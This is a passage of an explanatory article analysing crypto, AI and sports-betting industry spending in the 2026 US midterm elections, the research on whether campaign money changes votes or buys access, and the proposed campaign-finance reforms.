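AI money leans Democratic almost entirely because of Alex Bores's primary. Citation Needed's tracker shows $19.2 million spent supporting him and $8.2 million opposing him. White's method counts both amounts as help for Democrats, because attacks on Bores helped the other Democrats in the race. If AI groups supplied all $27.4 million, their spending in all other races leaned slightly Republican, with $28.8 million for Republicans and $22.8 million for Democrats.

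The same method makes both industries look friendlier to Democrats than they were. White counts $28.4 million of crypto and AI groups' spending on attacks as helping Democrats, but these groups spent only $3.7 million in total attacking Republicans. At least $24.7 million of the "help" therefore went to attacks on other Democrats, mostly in primaries. That is about a quarter of what the two industries spent on the Democratic side.

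Gifts to parties and candidates lean much further towards Republicans. By October, crypto and AI donors had given $193 million to Republican recipients, according to White. Based on her percentages, they had given about $24 million to Democratic ones. Another $288 million went to groups she classifies as nonpartisan or unknown, including the industries' own super PACs. Elon Musk and Jeff Yass probably account for much of the Republican money. But AI donors gave $42 million to Trump alone, nearly as much as AI committees spent helping Democrats.

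Sportsbooks mostly supported whichever party controlled a state's legislature, so the partisan split in their spending depends on which states they wanted to influence. Their spending looks about as Republican as crypto's, since their Republican affiliate accounted for about 77% of what their two affiliates had spent by mid-October.

### AI groups against each other

AI was the only one of the three industries whose large donors funded opposing campaigns over how strictly the government should regulate it. Leading the Future's network (about $34 million) and the groups that wanted stricter rules (about $44 million) account for nearly all of White's $79 million.

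Leading the Future's network and other AI groups opposed each other in only a few races. AI groups spent $32 million in those races, about 40% of all AI spending. About $27 million of that went to the fight over Bores and roughly $5 million to all the others. Otherwise, the two sides mostly supported candidates in different races, and some of those candidates will now serve together in Congress with different views on AI law.

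The division between the two AI networks still reduces the industry's overall influence, because a legislator whom one network attacks can hope for support from the other. Their combined spending is a reasonable measure of how much AI money was in the election, but not of how hard the industry pushed for any one policy.

Crypto donors disagreed about whether to help Democrats, but their committees usually backed the same side. Fairshake and Digital Freedom Fund both supported Jon Husted in Ohio, and Fellowship and Digital Freedom Fund both supported Ken Paxton in Texas. Paxton also received direct gifts from Tarek Mansour, the chief executive of the prediction market Kalshi, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *Big Tech and Crypto Money Is Flooding the Midterm Elections*.

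Sportsbooks were even more united, since four competitors paid for the same super PAC. Their main dispute was with prediction markets.

Leading the Future was also closer to Fairshake than to the other large AI network. Crypto and AI groups both spent money in 32 races. The Republican affiliates of Fairshake and Leading the Future both spent in 15 of those races and supported the same candidate each time. The two networks share a strategist and a main donor, so part of the apparent agreement between the two industries may come from the same people making decisions for both networks.

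### How the $250 million turned out

On the morning after the vote, White counted twelve competitive general-election races that had been decided. The side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of them. It later lost two more, in Michigan's 4th district and Montana's 1st, bringing the total to 11 losses in 14 races.

According to White, they spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side in the first twelve races, so 73% of the money backed losers. The $28.3 million looks too high, because her figures for Nebraska, Colorado and North Carolina, the only races where any of the money backed winners, add up to about $16 million. A chart in the same article shows $74 million out of $92.4 million, or 80%, backing losers, which fits those figures better.

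Most of the money the two industries spent on losing candidates went to the Ohio race. In the other eleven races, they spent only about $10 million on losers, less than they spent on winners, but their candidates still lost eight of the eleven. Those losses reflect poor results for Republicans, whom the groups had backed in nearly all these races.

The groups did better in close primaries, where they spent about $87 million. Crypto groups spent $17.9 million of that on losing candidates, and at least $19 million went to supporting Bores, who also lost. Across close primaries and competitive general elections, at least $111 million of the $179.9 million spent, or 62%, backed losing candidates.

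The remaining money, about $70 million, went almost entirely to candidates who were already likely to win. These candidates accounted for 125 of the 171 contests in White's count, which treats a primary and a general election for the same seat as separate contests. Crypto groups spent $1.8 million helping four of these favourites who won their primaries and then lost in November.

AI's combined record is harder to interpret than crypto's. White counts Colorado's 8th district as a win because Public First opposed the Republican who lost, but notes that other AI groups probably wouldn't see it as a shared victory. In North Carolina's 1st district, one AI group helped the Republican and another opposed her, so some AI money would be on the losing side whoever won.

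## Whether corporate election money changes votes and laws

Candidates backed by crypto and AI groups lost most of their close general elections, but donors can benefit even when their candidates lose, because spending can frighten or reward people already in office or get donors a meeting with them. Experiments suggest that campaigns persuade very few voters in general elections and that donors get better access to Congress. Whether money changes how legislators vote is much less certain.

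### Persuading voters

Researchers can test whether campaigning works by contacting some voters at random and comparing their choices with everyone else's. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier studies, mostly experiments of this kind, and added nine new ones run with a group that canvasses door to door. In the earlier studies, contact during the last two months of a general election persuaded about one voter in 800, and the true figure could easily be zero. The average effect in the nine new studies was zero.

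Contacting voters earlier in the campaign raised support by about 2 points when researchers measured it immediately. In the two experiments where they measured it again later, the effect had disappeared. Kalla and Broockman think that by November most voters have heard all they care to know about the candidates and vote for their party.

Most of those studies tested mail, phone calls and canvassing, while industry super PACs also buy a lot of television. Neighbouring counties in the same state can belong to different television markets, so similar voters see different numbers of ads. The table shows how much candidates in elections from 2000 to 2018 gained from airing 100 more ads than their opponents in the last two months of the campaign. Where it gives a range, one figure comes from comparing neighbouring counties and the other from comparing all counties.

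| Office | Gain in vote share from 100 extra ads |
|---|---|
| President | About 0.02 points |
| Senate | 0.04 to 0.06 points |
| Governor | 0.06 to 0.09 points |
| House | 0.08 to 0.09 points |
| State attorney general | 0.19 to 0.26 points |
| State treasurer | 0.34 to 0.35 points |

In a Senate race, going from one extreme of the usual advertising gap between candidates to the other changed the result by about 1 point. Sherrod Brown lost in 2024 by just over 3.5 points, according to The Land's *Crypto spent millions to defeat Sherrod Brown and elect allies*, and led by about 2 points when CNN called his 2026 race. So crypto ads probably didn't decide the 2024 race, and it's not surprising that they didn't decide the 2026 one. But the industry spent an unusually large amount in Ohio, which may have had more effect than advertising in a typical Senate race.

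### Primaries and little-known offices

Ads probably matter more in races for lower offices because voters know less about the candidates, and an ad can sway voters more when it is the first thing they hear about someone. In national surveys, nearly half of respondents couldn't say how liberal or conservative their House candidates were.

Voters in a primary can't use party labels to choose. The seven estimates from primaries that Kalla and Broockman collected average 4.5 points, far more than in general elections. But the margin of error runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 10.4, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The evidence is better for ballot measures, which also have no party labels. The 23 estimates for ballot measures average 3.2 points, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 5.0.

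On this evidence, the betting companies chose their contests well by promoting ballot initiatives and spending heavily on state legislative primaries. The television figures don't cover state legislatures, but the pattern in the table suggests that ads would work better in those races than in a Senate race. But the companies spent much of their money on candidates who were going to win anyway, so they may have changed few results.

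### Access to legislators

In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group, asked 191 House offices for a meeting about a bill to ban a chemical. In each district, about a dozen CREDO members who had given money to campaigns were willing to attend. CREDO told 64 randomly chosen offices that the visitors were campaign donors, and told the other 127 only that the visitors were constituents.

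Kalla and Broockman (2016) report in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* that 12.5% of the offices that knew about the donations offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4% of the other offices. These percentages represent only eight and three offices, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but chance alone would produce such a gap less than one time in 100. Offices that knew about the donations were hardly more likely to offer a meeting of any kind (48% against 43%), so the donors mainly gained access to more senior people.

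CREDO didn't say that its members had given to the legislator. That makes the result more relevant to super PACs, which can't give to candidates. A legislator may hope that a donor to other campaigns will help next time, or fear that the donor will help an opponent.

Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, tested city governments in five states with public records requests and found no evidence that donors had better access. But cities have a legal duty to answer such requests, whereas members of Congress can choose whom to meet. Access through donations may also be worth less to a large company such as Coinbase or DraftKings than to CREDO's members, because the company could probably get a meeting without giving anything.

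### Votes in Congress

The CREDO experiment provides little evidence about votes. Only nine House members signed on to the bill during the experiment, the same proportion of each group.

Most research has found that campaign money has little effect on legislators' votes. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) reviewed nearly 40 studies of PAC contributions and votes in Congress. In three out of four tests, the contributions had no measurable effect or seemed to make legislators less likely to vote the donor's way.

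They also examined how the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, rated House members between 1978 and 1994. The Chamber scores members from 0 to 100 by how often they vote the way it wants. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a score at most 2 points higher, while a change in the party holding the seat moved the score by more than 30 points. When the researchers compared each member's scores only with their own scores in other years, the effect of money disappeared.

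In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why companies don't give far more if money buys policy. "Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?", by Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues, takes its title from that puzzle. Defence firms gave $13.2 million in the 2000 cycle, when the government was spending about $134 billion a year on defence contracts. If gifts that small could secure contracts that large, every big company would be giving, but 40% of the Fortune 500 had no PAC. Ansolabehere's team concluded that most political giving is a way of taking part in politics, more like a gift to charity than an investment.

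That conclusion fits 2026 less well. The study mainly covered small, capped gifts from individuals, and the average PAC gift to a candidate was $1,700. DraftKings gave Win for America $39.2 million of company money, which is hard to see as anything but an investment. By the study's reasoning, a profitable investment should attract new investors, and AI and betting companies did copy Fairshake soon after its apparent success in 2024. They evidently expected the money to pay off, though they may have been wrong.

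*Move Fast and Break Everything* (Ferguson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on crypto. It studies House Democrats' votes in 2025 on the GENIUS Act, which 102 of them supported, and the CLARITY Act, which 78 supported. Each extra $1,000 a member had received from crypto interests was associated with 0.2% higher odds of voting for the GENIUS Act. An extra $100,000 corresponds to about 22% higher odds, or a 55% chance of voting yes instead of 50%.

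Conservative Democrats were also more likely to vote yes, as were members from districts with more rich households or more Hispanic residents. (Supporters had argued that crypto would make it cheaper to send money abroad.) A one-percentage-point increase in the share of a district's households earning over $200,000 was associated with about the same increase in the odds of a yes vote as $36,000 from crypto donors.

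These are correlations, so the industry may have given more to members who already agreed with it. An earlier study by three of the same researchers comes closer to isolating the effect of money. It followed Democrats who had voted for the Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010 and later had the chance to weaken it. Each extra $100,000 in contributions was associated with 13.9% higher odds that a member would do so. All of these members had initially supported the law, but donors could still have noticed who was wavering and given to them.

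### Telling a bought vote from a reward

Crypto donors openly support their political allies. Fortune's *Coinbase donates $25 million to super PAC Fairshake* (2024) reports that, of the candidates still in the running in June 2024, Fairshake had helped Dusty Johnson and Josh Gottheimer the most. Both had helped write an earlier crypto bill. Crypto executives gave $98,000 in 2023 and 2024 to Senator Bill Hagerty, who later introduced the GENIUS Act, as Washington Examiner's *Campaign cash buys Big Crypto allies on Capitol Hill* reports. For the midterms, Stand With Crypto planned to grade sitting members of Congress mainly on their votes, and Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* reports that crypto firms use the group's grades to decide whom to support.

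When an industry donates to legislators who already agree with it, the donations can appear to influence votes even when they don't. For example, if 60 of 100 legislators already support a bill and an industry donates only to those 60, every recipient may vote yes without the money having changed any votes.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose the industry gives only to the 20 undecided legislators and wins over ten of them. Half of the legislators who received money then vote yes, compared with 60 of the other 80, or 75%. The money seems to have hurt the bill, although it added ten yes votes.

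To tell a bought vote from a reward, a researcher would need to know how each legislator would have voted without the money. Nobody can observe that directly, but a few facts would help:

- where the legislator stood before the first gift or promise
- whether similar legislators who received nothing changed their position at the same time
- what the donor and the legislator's staff said to each other about the money
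- whether the gift was larger or smaller for some reason unrelated to the legislator's views

On crypto, the public has some evidence of the first two kinds and almost none of the others. The September Senate vote counts against the idea that Fairshake had bought Democrats' votes, since not even Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego supported taking up the CLARITY Act.

Rewards can also influence votes if legislators expect them. Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026) reported that in May 2026, Republicans who had promoted the crypto industry's bills were angry that Fairshake had $165 million and still hadn't said which races it would enter. They seem to have thought the industry owed them something. They might have supported the bills anyway, but a member who expects $1 million of advertising after a yes vote has an extra reason to vote yes.

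### Sherrod Brown's softer line on crypto

The threat of hostile ads is even harder to study than a gift, because a threat that works requires no spending. Kalla and Broockman compare researchers who count only money spent to police who study guns only in robberies where someone fires a shot. If a senator drops a bill for fear of Fairshake, no payment will appear in the filings.

Sherrod Brown's change of tone on crypto is the clearest sign of such fear in 2026. He stayed defiant throughout his 2024 campaign. In August 2025, Senator Tim Scott thanked a crypto conference in Wyoming for "getting rid of Sherrod Brown", according to Axios' *Sherrod Brown challenges crypto PACs to rematch in Senate bid* (2025). By then Brown was running again and saying that "cryptocurrency is a part of America's economy". His campaign manager later promised that he would keep an open mind and work to make sure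 crypto "expands opportunity". Strategists told Reuters that he had been quiet about crypto, even conciliatory.

He had an obvious reason to avoid another fight with Fairshake, but he may also have been appealing to Ohio voters who own crypto, as millions of Americans now do. He changed only what he said, since he wasn't in the Senate and couldn't vote there. His votes on crypto after January will be better evidence.

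The crypto industry spent heavily against Sherrod Brown again even though he had softened his criticism of it. Washington Examiner's *Crypto PACs still targeting Sherrod Brown even after he softened criticism* describes the preparations. If the industry was trying to influence other senators, the spending was probably a mistake. A threat works best when giving in makes it go away, and Brown's colleagues have now seen him soften, face the ads anyway and win.

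In March, Noosphere's *The Crypto Industry's Big Election Spending Highlights Political Risk of Super PACs* (2026) warned that a Democratic House would be far less likely to help an industry that had spent millions to defeat Democrats. Democrats now have both chambers, so the industry will find out next year whether that warning was right.

### When voters learn who paid

Industry groups seem to think their ads work better when viewers don't think about the industry. In New York, the Democratic affiliate of the super PAC Leading the Future ran an ad attacking Alex Bores over Palantir's work with the federal immigration agency ICE, according to Americans for Financial Reform. Joe Lonsdale, an early backer of Leading the Future, co-founded Palantir. Voters who disliked Palantir might have reacted differently to the ad if they had known this.

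Candidates in Illinois and South Carolina attacked opponents over industry money and won, but both were Democrats in a very good year for their party, so their wins don't settle whether the attacks gained them votes. Polls don't settle this either. The Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, but people can oppose a data centre without caring who paid for a senator's ads, or dislike the ads and still vote for the senator. A better test would show voters the same ad with and without the donors' names and compare how they vote.

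### Should companies be allowed to do this?

Public Citizen mainly objects that corporate money draws Congress's attention away from issues the public cares about. Claypool told Reuters that Congress spends "an inordinate amount of time" on crypto rules while people want cheaper groceries.

The complaint that this spending crowds out other issues is weak for campaigns but stronger for Congress. The industries' ads are mostly about Trump, health care and other familiar subjects, so they hardly push those subjects aside. In Congress, a chief of staff who spends half an hour with donors has half an hour less for everyone else, and the CREDO experiment suggests that donors get more of that time. But Congress might have spent months on crypto anyway, since the old rules were unclear and many people own crypto.

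The Institute for Free Speech, which opposes limits on political spending, regards independent spending as protected speech. On this view, people don't lose their right to speak when they form a company, and the government shouldn't decide who has said too much. Voters can hear an ad and reject it, as they did in Ohio.

Voters can only judge a speaker they can identify, and they can't tell from a name like Defend American Jobs that crypto companies fund the group. Fairshake can also influence a senator without running any ads, if the senator knows how much money it has. These are good arguments for disclosure but weaker ones for a ban, because any group that plans to speak has to raise the money first, and a rule against saving it would also restrict unions and environmental groups.

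Supporters of the new industries told Reuters that the spending gives those industries a voice that other corporate interests have long had. That's partly true, because oil and drug companies have spent heavily on elections and lobbying for decades, and a young industry has fewer established relationships in Congress. But crypto, AI and betting companies now give more than all other industries combined, so they have done much more than catch up, at least in this kind of spending.

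### Proposed remedies

Claypool recommends two bills and a constitutional amendment. Congress had passed none of them when he wrote in June.

The DISCLOSE Act would make groups that spend on elections, including nonprofits that can now keep their donors secret, name their large donors. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse and Representative Chris Pappas, both Democrats, reintroduced it in this Congress. Senate Republicans blocked an earlier version in 2022. The current bill could reveal who gave Public First Action the roughly $60 million that didn't come from Anthropic. It would make much less difference to Fairshake, Leading the Future or Win for America, which already report their donors.

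The Abolish Super PACs Act, from Representative Summer Lee and Senator Bernie Sanders, would limit how much anyone can give to a super PAC. If the law survived in court, it would end gifts as large as Coinbase's to Fairshake. A court struck down the last such limit in 2010, and opponents would sue again. Even if the limit stood, *Citizens United* would still let Coinbase buy unlimited ads itself. Those ads would name Coinbase as the buyer, and many companies would probably dislike being named.

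Senator Adam Schiff and three House Democrats have proposed a constitutional amendment to overturn *Citizens United*. It would go furthest, because it would also let Congress restrict companies' own spending. Its effect on rich individuals would depend on the wording. *Buckley v. Valeo* separately protects their independent spending, so if the amendment reversed only *Citizens United*, the Brockmans could still buy unlimited ads.

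The Campaign Legal Center also wants disclosure, an end to unlimited spending, and stronger rules to keep super PACs independent of candidates. The Federal Election Commission would need enough members to enforce such rules.

All three proposals lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will have 56 senators but would need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster against either bill, and President Trump could still veto a bill that passed. A constitutional amendment doesn't need the president's signature, but it needs two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators if all are present, and then the approval of 38 states.
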